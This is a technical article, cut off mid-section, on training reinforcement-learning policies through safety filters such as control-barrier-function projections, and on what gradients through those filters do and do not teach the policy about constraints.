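# What a learner can and cannot infer from gradients passed through a safety constraint

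## Background: safety filters and gradients through an optimization problem

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step, the controller observes the state of a system (such as a robot's position), chooses an action (such as a velocity), and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The policy is the learned function that maps a state to an action, or to a distribution over actions. It is usually a neural network, and training changes its parameters to increase the reward it collects over time.

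On a real machine, some of a policy's errors break things. A safety filter sits between the policy and the machine and changes an action only when it would break a safety constraint, typically by substituting the closest action that respects the constraint. The action the policy proposes is called the raw action, and the one the machine carries out is called the executed action. For many filters, it is possible to calculate how the executed action changes when the raw action changes slightly, and so to train the policy through the filter as though it were one more layer of the network. If the filter is sound, a robot trained this way will not hit anything, but it is much less obvious whether the policy has learned anything about the constraint.

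An alternative to a safety filter is to penalize collisions in the reward. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) tested this in *OptLayer* on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target near an obstacle, training it for 15,000 episodes at each of four penalty sizes. With a penalty of 20 per collision, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, because its best strategy was to rush to the target and start a new episode if it crashed. With a penalty of 1,000, it stayed near its starting pose and ignored the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 worked better, but the arm still had to collide many times to learn to avoid the obstacle.

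### The policy gradient

Let $x$ be the state, $u$ the action and $\pi_\theta$ a policy with parameters $\theta$. The learner tries to maximize the expected return $J(\theta)$, where the return is the discounted sum of future rewards. It does not know the system's dynamics, so it has to estimate the gradient of $J$ from experience. Most current methods do this with a critic, a learned estimate of the future reward that follows a state, $v(x)$, or a state and an action, $q(x,u)$.

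For a deterministic policy, one that returns a single action in each state, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\,\nabla_u q(x,u)\big],\qquad u=\pi_\theta(x).$$

The second factor, the slope of the critic, gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the predicted return. The first factor converts that change in the action into a change in the parameters.

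The sampled form applies to a stochastic policy, which draws its action from a distribution $\pi_\theta(u\,|\,x)$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(x,u)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u\,|\,x)\big].$$

Here $\Psi$ is a score for the action, often its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The learner tries actions and makes the ones with good scores more likely. This doesn't require the critic's gradient with respect to the action, a difference that becomes important once a safety filter is added.

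### One robot and one obstacle

Take a point robot on a plane whose velocity the policy commands directly, so that $\dot x=u$, and a round obstacle with centre $c$ that the robot must not come within distance $D$ of. Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, use this setting, with the safety function

$$h(x)=\|x-c\|-D.$$

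The robot is safe as long as $h(x)\ge 0$. That is a statement about position, though, and the filter needs a rule about velocity.

The rate at which $h$ changes is $\nabla h(x)^\top u$, where $\nabla h(x)$ is the unit vector that points from the obstacle's centre to the robot. One could demand that $h$ never decrease, but then the robot could never get any closer to the obstacle, even from a mile away. One could instead demand it only on the edge of the circle, which is the condition that Nagumo found in the 1940s for a system to stay inside a set. A control barrier function extends Nagumo's condition to the whole safe region by allowing $h$ to decrease, but more and more slowly as the edge approaches:

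$$\nabla h(x)^\top u\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(x),\qquad \alpha>0.$$

If this holds at every moment, $h$ can shrink no faster than $e^{-\alpha t}$ and so never becomes negative.

For example, if the obstacle is at the origin with $D=1$, the robot is at $(-1.5,\,0)$, and $\alpha=1$, then $h=0.5$, $\nabla h=(-1,0)$, and the condition reduces to $u_1\le 0.5$. The robot may approach the obstacle at up to half a unit per second and may retreat or move sideways at any speed. Although the forbidden region is a disc in the space of positions, the allowed velocities at any given position form a half-plane.

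The same thing happens for a much larger class of systems. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, treat dynamics of the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, in which the action enters linearly although the state need not. They define $h$ as a control barrier function if every state offers some admissible action with

$$\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ may now be any strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Any sufficiently smooth controller that respects the inequality keeps the system in the safe set, provided the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary. It also drives the system back if noise has pushed it out.

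The safety guarantee is for continuous time, but policies act in discrete steps. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, bound the resulting error and show that it vanishes as the step shrinks, which is reassuring for a simulator with steps of a hundredth of a second or less. A harder problem is finding a valid barrier function. Filtering is easy once you have one, but *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies finding one under limited inputs as the main challenge. Plain distance works for a robot that can stop instantly, but a robot with weak brakes needs a function that accounts for its stopping distance.

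### The projection as a small quadratic program

The safe action set is the set of actions allowed in the current state. Projection maps a raw action $u$ to the closest point $\bar u$ of that set. For the robot this means solving

$$\min_{\bar u}\ \tfrac12\|\bar u-u\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^\top\bar u\ge-\alpha h(x).$$

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic in the unknown and the constraint is linear. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) is an early statement of the approach. If the robot at $(-1.5,0)$ proposes the velocity $(2,1)$, the projection returns $(0.5,1)$. This reduces the speed towards the obstacle to the limit and keeps the sideways speed the same. A proposal of $(0.2,1)$ passes through unchanged.

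With a single linear constraint there is no need for a numerical solver. Writing $a=\nabla h(x)$ and $b=-\alpha h(x)$, the answer is $\bar u=u$ when $a^\top u\ge b$, and otherwise

$$\bar u=u+\frac{b-a^\top u}{\|a\|^2}\,a.$$

Yang and colleagues train in 4,096 simulated environments at once, so they use this formula to avoid solving an optimization problem at every step in each environment.

Real problems have more constraints, and each adds a row to the program. Pham and colleagues write a robot arm's joint limits as rows. *A Differentiable Interior-Point Method in Single Precision* (2026) describes a filter for several robots moving in a plane, with one barrier for each pair of robots and one for each pairing of a robot with an obstacle, in a single program. The network outputs the barrier gains $\alpha$ as well as the raw velocities, so training can change how cautious the filter is.

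The safe action set also has to account for what happens after the next instant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) distinguishes an action that breaks no constraint now from an action after which the system can still stay safe at all later times. A filter has to enforce the second, stricter condition. Otherwise it may permit an action that breaks no constraint now but leaves no safe action later.

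Adding a safety filter only after training can produce a poor policy because, as Gros and colleagues point out, the safe action closest to the best action overall need not be the best safe action. Suppose the robot's goal lies directly behind the obstacle and the policy has learned to drive straight at the goal. The projection removes speed towards the obstacle and adds no sideways motion, so the robot creeps up to the edge of the circle and stays there, safe but unable to reach the goal. A good policy would have gone around the obstacle. This is a good reason to include the filter during training, and then it matters how the gradient accounts for it.

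### Multipliers and the conditions for a solution

The closed formula above is easy to differentiate, but most filters don't have one. The general method starts from the equations that a solution must satisfy.

A constraint is active if it holds with equality at the solution, so that it limits the action. For $(2,1)$ the barrier constraint is active; for $(0.2,1)$ it is inactive and might as well not exist. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ attaches a price to the constraint. It enters through the Lagrangian, which adds the priced constraint to the objective:

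$$L(\bar u,\lambda)=\tfrac12\|\bar u-u\|^2+\lambda\,(b-a^\top\bar u).$$

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions then characterize the solution:

$$\bar u-u-\lambda a=0,\qquad a^\top\bar u\ge b,\qquad \lambda\ge0,\qquad \lambda\,(b-a^\top\bar u)=0.$$

Under the first condition, the correction $\bar u-u$ points along the constraint's normal vector $a$, and $\lambda$ sets its size. The middle two require that the executed action be allowed and that $\lambda$ not be negative. The last, complementary slackness, requires that the constraint be active or $\lambda$ be zero. In the running example, the correction is $(-1.5,0)$ and $a=(-1,0)$, so $\lambda=1.5$. For the harmless proposal, $\lambda=0$.

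### Differentiating a solution

Now change the raw action by a tiny amount $du$ and ask how the solution moves. The state stays fixed, so $a$ and $b$ do too. The two equalities among the KKT conditions must still hold after the change, and differentiating them gives a linear system for the unknown changes $d\bar u$ and $d\lambda$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} I & -a\\ \lambda a^\top & a^\top\bar u-b\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} d\bar u\\ d\lambda\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix} du\\ 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

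We can compute the gradient of an optimization problem's solution by writing down the KKT conditions, differentiating them, and solving a linear system. This method is called implicit differentiation because it doesn't require an explicit formula for the solution.

If the constraint is inactive, $\lambda=0$ and the second row forces $d\lambda=0$, so $d\bar u=du$ and the executed action moves exactly as the raw action does. If the constraint is active with a positive multiplier, the second row becomes $a^\top d\bar u=0$, and the solution is

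$$d\bar u=\Big(I-\frac{aa^\top}{\|a\|^2}\Big)\,du.$$

The matrix in front of $du$ is the Jacobian of the filter. For the robot that proposed $(2,1)$ it has a 1 for the sideways direction and zeros everywhere else, so a small change in the proposed speed towards the obstacle has no effect on what the robot does. (When the constraint is active and $\lambda$ is also zero, the second row vanishes and the derivative is undefined.)

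Sensitivity analysis, the branch of optimization that studies how solutions respond to changes in a problem, had used this idea for decades before *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) built it into a neural network layer. The layer solves a general quadratic program whose matrices may all depend on the previous layer, then backpropagates gradients by solving one more linear system. The solver has already factorized that system's matrix, so the backward pass adds almost no computation. Most of the computation goes into solving the quadratic program, and it grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints. Even so, the OptNet solver took 0.18 seconds on average for a batch of 128 programs, each with 100 variables and 100 constraints, compared with 4.7 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi.

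Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, extended the method to a large class of convex problems and built it into CVXPY, a widely used modelling language, so users no longer had to rewrite their problems as matrices by hand. The main alternative is unrolling. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) explains that unrolling differentiates every step the solver took, while the implicit method differentiates the optimality conditions at the solution.

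*OptNet* shows that a layer can learn constraints from gradients through an optimization problem when the constraint matrices are themselves trainable parameters. In one experiment, a layer trained on 9,000 small Sudoku puzzles and their solutions learned most of the game's rules with no prior information about them. The usual safety filter differs because an engineer fixes the constraint in advance and only the policy upstream of it learns.

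### In the policy or in the environment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes filtered training as a sequence of steps: the policy maps the state to a raw action $u$, the filter $\Phi$ maps that to the executed action $\bar u=\Phi(x,u)$, and the system returns a new state and a reward. The sequence is the same in every case, but the step at which the learner's own part ends varies.

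With the filter in the policy (the literature's term is safe policy RL, or SP-RL), the filter is the policy's last layer. The critic evaluates executed actions, and the deterministic gradient passes through the filter by the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x)\;\nabla_u\Phi(x,u)\;\nabla_{\bar u}\,q(x,\bar u)\big].$$

The middle factor is the Jacobian of the filter. In a recent example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a neural network replaces the hand-written barrier function and a closed-form projection keeps the filter differentiable.

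With the filter in the environment (safe environment RL, or SE-RL), the learner treats the filter as part of the unknown system. The critic evaluates raw actions, and the gradient is the ordinary one,

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x)\;\nabla_u\,q^{\text{env}}(x,u)\big],$$

with no Jacobian in it. The critic records that the robot proposed $(2,1)$ and what reward followed. Nothing in its data mentions that the robot actually moved at $(0.5,1)$, so it has to pick up the filter's effect from experience.

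With perfect critics, these two derivatives would agree wherever they exist. The value of a raw action in the filtered environment is the value of the executed action it turns into, so $q^{\text{env}}(x,u)=q(x,\Phi(x,u))$, and differentiating both sides gives the filter's Jacobian again. In practice, one method computes the filter's effect exactly and the other approximates it with a neural network, and it isn't obvious in advance which is better for learning. Markgraf and colleagues also prove that the best achievable return is the same for both placements, so any difference between them must arise during learning.

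For sampled gradients, the distinction can disappear. Projection maps many raw actions to the boundary of the safe action set, so the distribution of executed actions generally has no usable formula. Gros and colleagues showed that the gradient estimate remains unbiased without this formula if the learner scores the executed action but uses the log-probability of the raw one, which also requires no Jacobian. Markgraf and colleagues prove that when the critic also depends only on the state, as in several popular algorithms, both placements produce identical updates from the same starting parameters. The choice of placement therefore matters most for deterministic policies.

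A robot's path and rewards may not show what its policy learned about a constraint from either kind of training. Two robots could follow the same path around the circle and earn the same rewards while proposing different velocities. The first proposes velocities that would take it through the obstacle, and the filter corrects them at every step. The second proposes velocities that go around, so the filter never acts. The difference shows only when someone takes the filter away. Engineers have good reasons to remove it. Yang and colleagues note that a humanoid robot has little computing power to spare and only noisy estimates of its own state, both of which make a filter hard to run outside the simulator. Even the second robot has never experienced a collision, because the filter prevented every one, so it may have learned where the edge of the circle lies without learning anything about why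 the circle is there.

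## What a projection tells the learner and what it erases

Suppose a safety filter caps one component of the action, so that the safe action set contains every $u=(u_1,u_2)$ with $u_1\le 1$. Here $u_1$ could be a robot's speed towards an obstacle and $u_2$ its sideways speed. The filter turns the raw action $(3,2)$ into the executed action $(1,2)$. In the form $a^\top u\ge b$ used in the background, this constraint has $a=(-1,0)$ and $b=-1$.

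When the constraint is active, differentiating the closed formula for the projection with $a$ and $b$ held fixed gives the Jacobian $I-aa^\top/\|a\|^2$, the same as implicit differentiation. The matrix $aa^\top/\|a\|^2$ extracts the part of a small change that points along the normal $a$, perpendicular to the boundary. Subtracting it leaves the part that runs along the boundary. In the example, the projection keeps changes in $u_2$ and removes changes in $u_1$.

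In any number of dimensions, one active linear constraint removes exactly one direction and leaves the others at full strength.

The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the same matrix. If $g$ is the gradient of the reward (or of the critic) at the executed action, the raw action receives $g$ minus its component along $a$. Replacing $a$ with $-a$ doesn't change the matrix, so the filter deletes the normal component of $g$ whether it points out of the safe action set or back into it. Deleting a component that points back into the set causes most of the problems.

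### Two training runs

A simplified example leaves out the state and the neural network, so training adjusts the raw action directly. The reward is minus half the squared distance from the executed action $\bar u$ to a peak $p$, so its slope at $\bar u$ is $p-\bar u$. Each update adds a tenth of the gradient to the raw action.

In the first run, the reward peaks at $(0,0)$, well inside the safe action set, and the raw action starts at $(3,2)$. The executed action is $(1,2)$, where the reward gradient is $(-1,-2)$, and multiplying by the projection's Jacobian gives $(0,-2)$. The raw action therefore moves to $(3,1.8)$, then to $(3,1.62)$. After 50 updates, $u_2$ is about 0.01 and $u_1$ is exactly 3. The executed action approaches $(1,0)$, with a reward of $-0.5$, although $(0,0)$ is also safe and earns 0. If the raw action had started at $(0.5,2)$, the filter would never have acted, and the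 same procedure would have found the peak.

For the second run, put the peak at $(3,0)$, outside the safe action set, and start from $(0.5,2)$.

| Update | Raw action | Executed action | Slope of the reward | Gradient on the raw action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (2.5, −2) | (2.5, −2) |
| 1 | (0.75, 1.8) | (0.75, 1.8) | (2.25, −1.8) | (2.25, −1.8) |
| 2 | (0.975, 1.62) | (0.975, 1.62) | (2.025, −1.62) | (2.025, −1.62) |
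| 3 | (1.1775, 1.458) | (1, 1.458) | (2, −1.458) | (0, −1.458) |
| 4 | (1.1775, 1.312) | (1, 1.312) | (2, −1.312) | (0, −1.312) |

The executed action converges to $(1,0)$, which is the best safe action, so a test of the filtered system would show nothing to improve. The raw action converges to $(1.1775,0)$, which is unsafe. The excess of 0.1775 is meaningless because it depends only on the starting point and the step size. With steps of 0.01 instead of 0.1, $u_1$ stops changing at about 1.016.

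The gradient can carry a raw action out of the safe action set but can't bring it back. Critics are usually wrong at first, so suppose the critic places the peak at $(3,0)$ and corrects it to $(0,0)$ only after $u_1$ has frozen at 1.1775. The raw action stays where it is, the filter keeps executing $u_1=1$, and the learner gets no benefit from the correction in that direction.

In a neural network, the raw action is not completely frozen, because all states share the same parameters and updates made for other states also move it. Those updates may move it back inside or just as easily push it further out, and the reward in this state does not counteract the outward push.

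### Action aliasing and the flat-lining critic

The raw actions $(1.01,2)$, $(3,2)$ and $(300,2)$ all execute as $(1,2)$. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing and state it for any convex safe action set by means of the normal cone. At a boundary point $u^b$, the normal cone contains every direction $n$ with

$$n^\top(v-u^b)\le 0\quad\text{for every safe action } v,$$

which means that $n$ never makes an acute angle with a step back into the set. Every unsafe action of the form $u^b+\zeta n$, with $\zeta>0$, projects to $u^b$. On a flat stretch of boundary the cone is a single ray. In the example, it is the ray that leaves $(1,2)$ in the direction of increasing $u_1$.

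All raw actions on that ray lead to the same next state and the same reward. The value of an action is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the value is also the same:

$$q(x,\,u^b+\zeta n)=q(x,\,u^b).$$

Markgraf and colleagues call this the flat-lining critic. It arises when the filter is in the environment, because the critic then evaluates raw actions. Outside the safe action set, a perfect critic is flat along the whole ray and has no slope in $u_1$, so both runs above would come out the same with this placement. With the filter in the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions and has no flat region, but the Jacobian removes the same component during backpropagation.

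Markgraf and colleagues illustrate both effects with an experiment much like the two runs. They fixed one state of a simulated quadrotor, trained a critic on actions from a random policy, and adjusted a single action with 50 gradient steps. The best action in this state was safe, and without a filter the steps reached it. With the filter in the environment, the raw action never entered the safe action set, and even its projection missed the best action. With the filter in the policy, the action made no progress across the boundary and also missed the best action.

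They repeated this for a point robot with an obstacle between it and its goal, where the best action overall was unsafe. With the filter in the environment, the raw action settled outside the safe action set, directly across the boundary from the best safe action, so the filter mapped it to that action, as in the second run. With the filter in the policy, the action got stuck at a corner of the set.

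The two placements differed here because the critic was imperfect. A learned critic smoothly approximates a surface that has a kink at the boundary, and it often keeps some slope just outside that boundary. Markgraf and colleagues point out that this error may help, whereas the zero in the filter's Jacobian is exact however accurate the critic is.

Random exploration also recovers a little of the signal. Suppose the policy draws $u_1$ from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the peak is at $(0,0)$. About 2% of the samples fall below 1, where the filter doesn't act, and those samples mostly get higher rewards. The average gradient with respect to the mean is about $-0.014$, compared with $-3$ if there were no filter. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about $-0.00003$. Sampling helps only if some samples land inside the safe action set, so a policy that has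 moved far outside it, or has stopped exploring, gains almost nothing.

### Corners

With a second cap, $u_2\le 1$, the raw action $(3,2)$ executes as $(1,1)$, where both constraints are active and the Jacobian is the zero matrix. Small changes to the raw action don't change the executed action, so training stops immediately, regardless of where the peak is. The normal cone at this corner is a whole quadrant, so every raw action with both components above 1 becomes $(1,1)$.

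For several linear constraints, stack the normals of the active ones as the rows of a matrix $A$. The Jacobian is

$$P=I-A^\top(AA^\top)^{+}A,$$

where the plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalized inverse that copes with redundant rows. Each independent row removes one more direction, and a row that repeats another removes nothing. Gros and colleagues write the same matrix as $NN^\top$, where the columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions still free. When the active constraints block the action completely, no such directions remain and the matrix is zero.

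Raw actions can easily project to a corner of the safe set. Suppose the safe set is the square in which both components lie between $-1$ and 1, and an untrained policy spreads its raw actions evenly over the square from $-10$ to 10. Only 1% of the raw actions are safe. Another 18% project to an edge and keep only the gradient component along that edge, and the remaining 81% project to a corner and receive no gradient. This can also happen in higher dimensions. *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of a set that caps each of $n$ coordinates at 1. A proposal of 2 in every coordinate projects to the corner $(1,\dots,1)$, where the exact Jacobian has rank 0 for any $n$.

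In one dimension, every boundary point is a corner in this sense, because there is no direction along the boundary. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues encountered this in a pendulum task with a single control input, described in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They prove that for safe action sets of a common polytope type, wherever the derivative exists and every active constraint has a positive multiplier, the Jacobian has full rank if the raw action is safe and loses rank if it isn't. When the reward's gradient is parallel to the boundary's normal, the projection removes all of it, and training can stay stuck indefinitely. For the pendulum, this happens whenever the filter changes the action. They attribute an increase in failed runs to this, though only from one in ten to two in ten.

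### Suppression as a virtue

Some researchers welcome the missing component. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, use a projection as the last layer of a network that makes predictions about people. The layer adjusts a batch of predictions as little as possible so that, for example, the average predictions for two groups differ by no more than a set tolerance. They prove that every eigenvalue of the layer's Jacobian is 0 or 1 and that, for any gradient vector $v$,

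$$A\,(Pv)=0,$$

where the rows of $A$ are again the normals of the active constraints. Nothing of the gradient remains across the active boundary. They call this gradient suppression and count it in the layer's favour, because backpropagation never encourages the model to move in a direction that would break an active fairness constraint. *DiffSlack* (2026), which projects network outputs onto nonlinear constraints, describes the same effect as "implicit constraint supervision", since only directions compatible with the constraint reach the network.

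The theorem is correct, but it supports only half of this reading. A zero component doesn't train the network to break the constraint more, but it doesn't train it to break it less either. The signal can also be identical for a raw output slightly outside the set and one far outside, so calling it "supervision" is generous.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the raw output matters. Nobody plans to detach the fairness layer after training. In an experiment on wage predictions, Troxell and colleagues found that applying a projection only after training lowered the predictions for 319 of 1,200 employees. They list this count as not applicable to the fairness layer, apparently because they don't regard its raw outputs as predictions.

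Helm, Doerr and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients*, even make use of unsafe raw actions, though "infeasible" would be a better word for them. Their network proposes production targets for a supply chain, a quadratic program reduces the targets to what capacity and materials allow, and a final step rounds the result to whole units. They prove that if the targets exceed the projected plan in every coordinate, the rounded plan is at a limit in at least one coordinate. The network can therefore use up a scarce resource by setting targets that require more than is available. This is sensible for a factory, because its capacity limits will still apply at deployment.

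Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026), in *Only Project Once*, think that when a network predicts solutions to constrained optimization problems, repairing its predictions should only be a final clean-up. The usual training methods repair each prediction in several steps, differentiate through the repair, and penalize any violation that remains. If the repair succeeds, the penalty is zero and does not train the network to satisfy the constraints itself. On a toy problem with one linear and one nonlinear constraint, networks trained this way had large violations before the repair and still had large ones after its first step. Aebersold and colleagues therefore compute the training loss from the raw prediction.

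Whether the raw action matters depends on deployment, and it may well not. But the first run above fails even if the filter stays on forever, because the executed action was stuck at $(1,0)$ when $(0,0)$ was safe and better. Suppression is harmless to a permanently filtered system only if the best safe action lies on the face where the raw action projects. Troxell and colleagues may have seen a version of this. When trained with large batches, their layer did worse than the alternatives on six to eight of 32 synthetic datasets, all with tight bounds on the individual predictions. They suspect local minima. Lost gradients are a plausible cause, because every bound that becomes active removes another direction from the gradient.

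### What gets through

The filter passes the part of the gradient that runs along the boundary and never amplifies it. The raw action receives only this part when the boundary is flat, and slightly more when it is curved.

Suppose the limit applies to total speed, so that the safe action set is a ball, $\|u\|\le r$. The projection shortens any longer action to length $r$, and its Jacobian outside the ball is

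$$\frac{r}{\|u\|}\Big(I-\frac{uu^\top}{\|u\|^2}\Big).$$

The normal component is zero as before, but the remaining components are now multiplied by $r/\|u\|$. With $r=1$, a small sideways change to the raw action $(1.5,0)$ moves the projected action two thirds as far, and the same change to $(3,0)$ moves it one third as far.

The factor comes from the multiplier. Gros and colleagues give the general Jacobian as

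$$M=N(N^\top HN)^{-1}N^\top,$$

where $H$ is the identity plus the curvature of the active constraints, weighted by their multipliers. Flat constraints have no curvature, so $H=I$ and the multipliers drop out. For the ball, write the constraint as $\tfrac12(\|\bar u\|^2-r^2)\le0$. Then $H=(1+\mu)I$, and the conditions for a solution give $1+\mu=\|u\|/r$. The further out the raw action is, the larger the multiplier $\mu$ and the weaker the gradient.

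The gradient's size thus gives the learner a hint of how deep the violation is, but the hint is hard to use because a small gradient could mean either that the raw action is far outside or that the executed action is nearly optimal. The gradient also has no inward component. Each update is at right angles to $u$, so it lengthens the raw action and makes the violation slightly worse. For example, a sideways step of 0.4 from $(3,0)$ gives a length of about 3.03, which makes the next gradient a little weaker.

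Limits that depend on the state are more informative. For a fixed raw action, the closed formula gives

$$\frac{\partial\bar u}{\partial b}=\frac{a}{\|a\|^2},$$

so the executed action moves with the limit, in exactly the direction that the raw action can no longer influence. If earlier actions helped to set the limit, a learner that differentiates through time can pass the gradient back to them.

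Walter and colleagues train in this way with a differentiable simulator, a program that can calculate how the next state changes with the action. With $x'$ for the next state, the gradient of a reward $r(x,\bar u,x')$ is

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial u}=\Big(\frac{\partial r}{\partial\bar u}+\frac{\partial r}{\partial x'}\frac{\partial x'}{\partial\bar u}\Big)\frac{\partial\bar u}{\partial u}.$$

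The filter's Jacobian multiplies both terms, so the gradient for the current raw action loses the normal component of the action's immediate effect and of its effect on the next state. But rewards also depend on earlier actions through the states they led to, so full backpropagation has to unroll the whole trajectory. If that calculation includes the limit $b(x)$, the missing component can reappear.

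For example, suppose an earlier decision $w$ uses up some shared resource, leaving a later cap of $u_1\le1.5-w$. With $w=0.5$ the cap is 1, as before. At the end of the second run, the policy's raw action is $(1.1775,0)$, and the peak is at $(3,0)$. The reward's slope in the executed $u_1$ is 2, and none of it reaches the raw $u_1$. However, a small increase in $w$ lowers the executed $u_1$ by the same amount, so the gradient on $w$ is $-2$, equal in size to the component the filter removed from the later action. This gradient favors using less of the resource earlier.

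Helm and colleagues study inventory problems that have this structure, because each period's limits depend on the state left by earlier production decisions. They also train through a differentiable simulator and report that training diverges if the learner ignores the projection's derivatives. A learner without a differentiable simulator can get similar information from its critic, since the value of an earlier action includes any reward lost later to a tighter limit, but it then has to learn the connection from experience.

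If the normal turns as the state changes, the gradient also depends on the size of the correction. The robot from the background is at $(-1.5,0)$, with a round obstacle at the origin. It proposes $(2,1)$ and executes $(0.5,1)$, with a multiplier of 1.5. If the robot were a small distance $\varepsilon$ further in the direction of $u_2$, the normal would tilt, and the filter's push away from the obstacle would have a sideways component of $\varepsilon$. For a faster proposal of $(3,1)$, the multiplier is 2.5 and the sideways component would be about $1.67\,\varepsilon$. A learner that differentiates through the state can therefore learn that being off-centre helps it around the obstacle, and this signal grows with the multiplier. The gradient again reaches the earlier actions that set the robot's position, but the current proposal still receives no gradient in the direction normal to the boundary.

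### What the filter computes but does not pass on

When the filter projects the raw action $(3,2)$ to $(1,2)$, it computes that the constraint is active, the correction is $(-2,0)$ and the multiplier is 2. For the raw action $(1.01,2)$, the correction is $(-0.01,0)$ and the multiplier is 0.01. The first action is two hundred times as far outside the safe action set as the second, but both execute as $(1,2)$ and receive the same gradient.

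The multiplier appears in the linear system that produces the derivative, but for an active constraint it only multiplies the condition $a^\top d\bar u=0$. Any positive value divides out, so the derivative does not depend on the multiplier's size.

An engineer can read the multiplier or the correction from the solver's output without extra computation and use it to add a training signal, such as a penalty on the size of the correction. Differentiating the reward through the filter doesn't produce this signal, so the engineer has to add it deliberately.

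The multiplier is the rate at which half the squared correction grows as the limit tightens, not a measure of how much the constraint matters. At the end of the second run it is 0.1775, because the raw action is 0.1775 outside the safe action set. Relaxing the cap there would raise the reward at a rate of 2. The first number describes the raw action and the second describes the constraint's effect on reward, but neither measures the harm that the constraint prevents.

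### Constraints with the same face

Troxell and colleagues prove that linear constraints divide the space of raw outputs, apart from boundaries of zero volume, into finitely many flat-sided regions, one for each possible set of active constraints. Within a region, the projection is a single affine map, $Pz+c$, where $z$ is the raw output and $P$ and $c$ depend only on the active constraints.

Two filters therefore produce the same gradient on the raw action if the reward is the same and their safe action sets share the same face around the executed action. Suppose one engineer caps $u_1$ at 1 because there is a wall ahead, a second because the motor would overheat, and a third by mistake, having meant to type 10. All three filters turn $(3,2)$ into $(1,2)$ and multiply the same slope by the same matrix. The reward doesn't distinguish the wall from the motor either, because the filter prevents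 the crash and the overheating before either can affect it. The rest of the safe set doesn't affect the gradient, so a half-plane and a large box are interchangeable as long as they coincide near $(1,2)$. Rewriting the constraint as $10u_1\le10$ divides the multiplier by ten but doesn't change the gradient.

The two caps can produce different gradients when their limits vary with the state. The wall cap tightens as the robot gets closer, and the motor cap tightens as the temperature rises. A learner that differentiates through time will therefore receive different gradients on its earlier actions, and one that visits many states will encounter the two caps in different places. These differences come entirely from how $a$ and $b$ change with the state. If two constraints have the same $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ in and around every state the learner visits, then training with the same random numbers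 produces the same sequence of updates under either constraint, even if violating one would scratch the robot's paint and violating the other would injure a person.

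## Where the derivative is undefined or unreliable

With a cap of $u_1\le1$, the executed speed is $\min(u_1,1)$, which has slope 1 below the cap and slope 0 above it. At exactly 1, the constraint is active but the raw action needs no correction, and the derivative is undefined because the left and right slopes differ. The filter has a kink like this wherever a constraint starts or stops being active.

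With a second cap, $u_2\le1$, four regions meet at the corner $(1,1)$:

| Raw action | Active constraints | Jacobian of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.99) | none | identity |
| (1.01, 0.99) | $u_1\le1$ | keeps $u_2$, removes $u_1$ |
| (0.99, 1.01) | $u_2\le1$ | keeps $u_1$, removes $u_2$ |
| (1.01, 1.01) | both | zero |

These raw actions are within 0.03 of one another, and their executed actions are even closer, but the policy receives the full gradient at one and none at another.

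### Two conditions for a derivative

Strict complementarity requires every active constraint to have a positive multiplier. The raw action $(1,\,0.5)$ fails this condition because it lies exactly on the cap, where the cap's multiplier is zero. Linghu, Liu and Deng (2026), in *A Penalty Approach for Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers*, point out that the linear system for the derivative becomes degenerate at such weakly active constraints. If $u_1$ falls slightly, the executed action changes with it, but if $u_1$ rises slightly, the executed action stays the same.

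Linear independence requires that no active constraint's normal be a linear combination of the others. Suppose an engineer accidentally enters the cap $u_1\le1$ twice. For the raw action $(3,2)$, the two multipliers must add up to 2, but any split will do, so the linear system has no unique solution. The earlier pseudoinverse formula for the Jacobian still works. Dependent constraints are therefore mostly a minor problem in the solver when the safe action set is fixed, but they become more serious when the constraints change with the state.

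*Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés, 2023) shows how the smoothness of the executed action depends on these conditions, for convex problems whose smooth objective and constraints depend on the state. If strict complementarity and independence both hold, the action is a continuously differentiable function of the state. If strict complementarity fails, the action can have kinks but is still locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state it changes by at most some fixed multiple of the change in the state. If independence also fails, but some action satisfies every constraint with room to spare, the executed action is continuous but its rate of change may have no bound. If no action satisfies every constraint with room to spare, the executed action can jump. These conditions matter for safety as well as training, because the usual safety guarantee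 for a barrier filter assumes a locally Lipschitz controller.

### What the software returns at a kink

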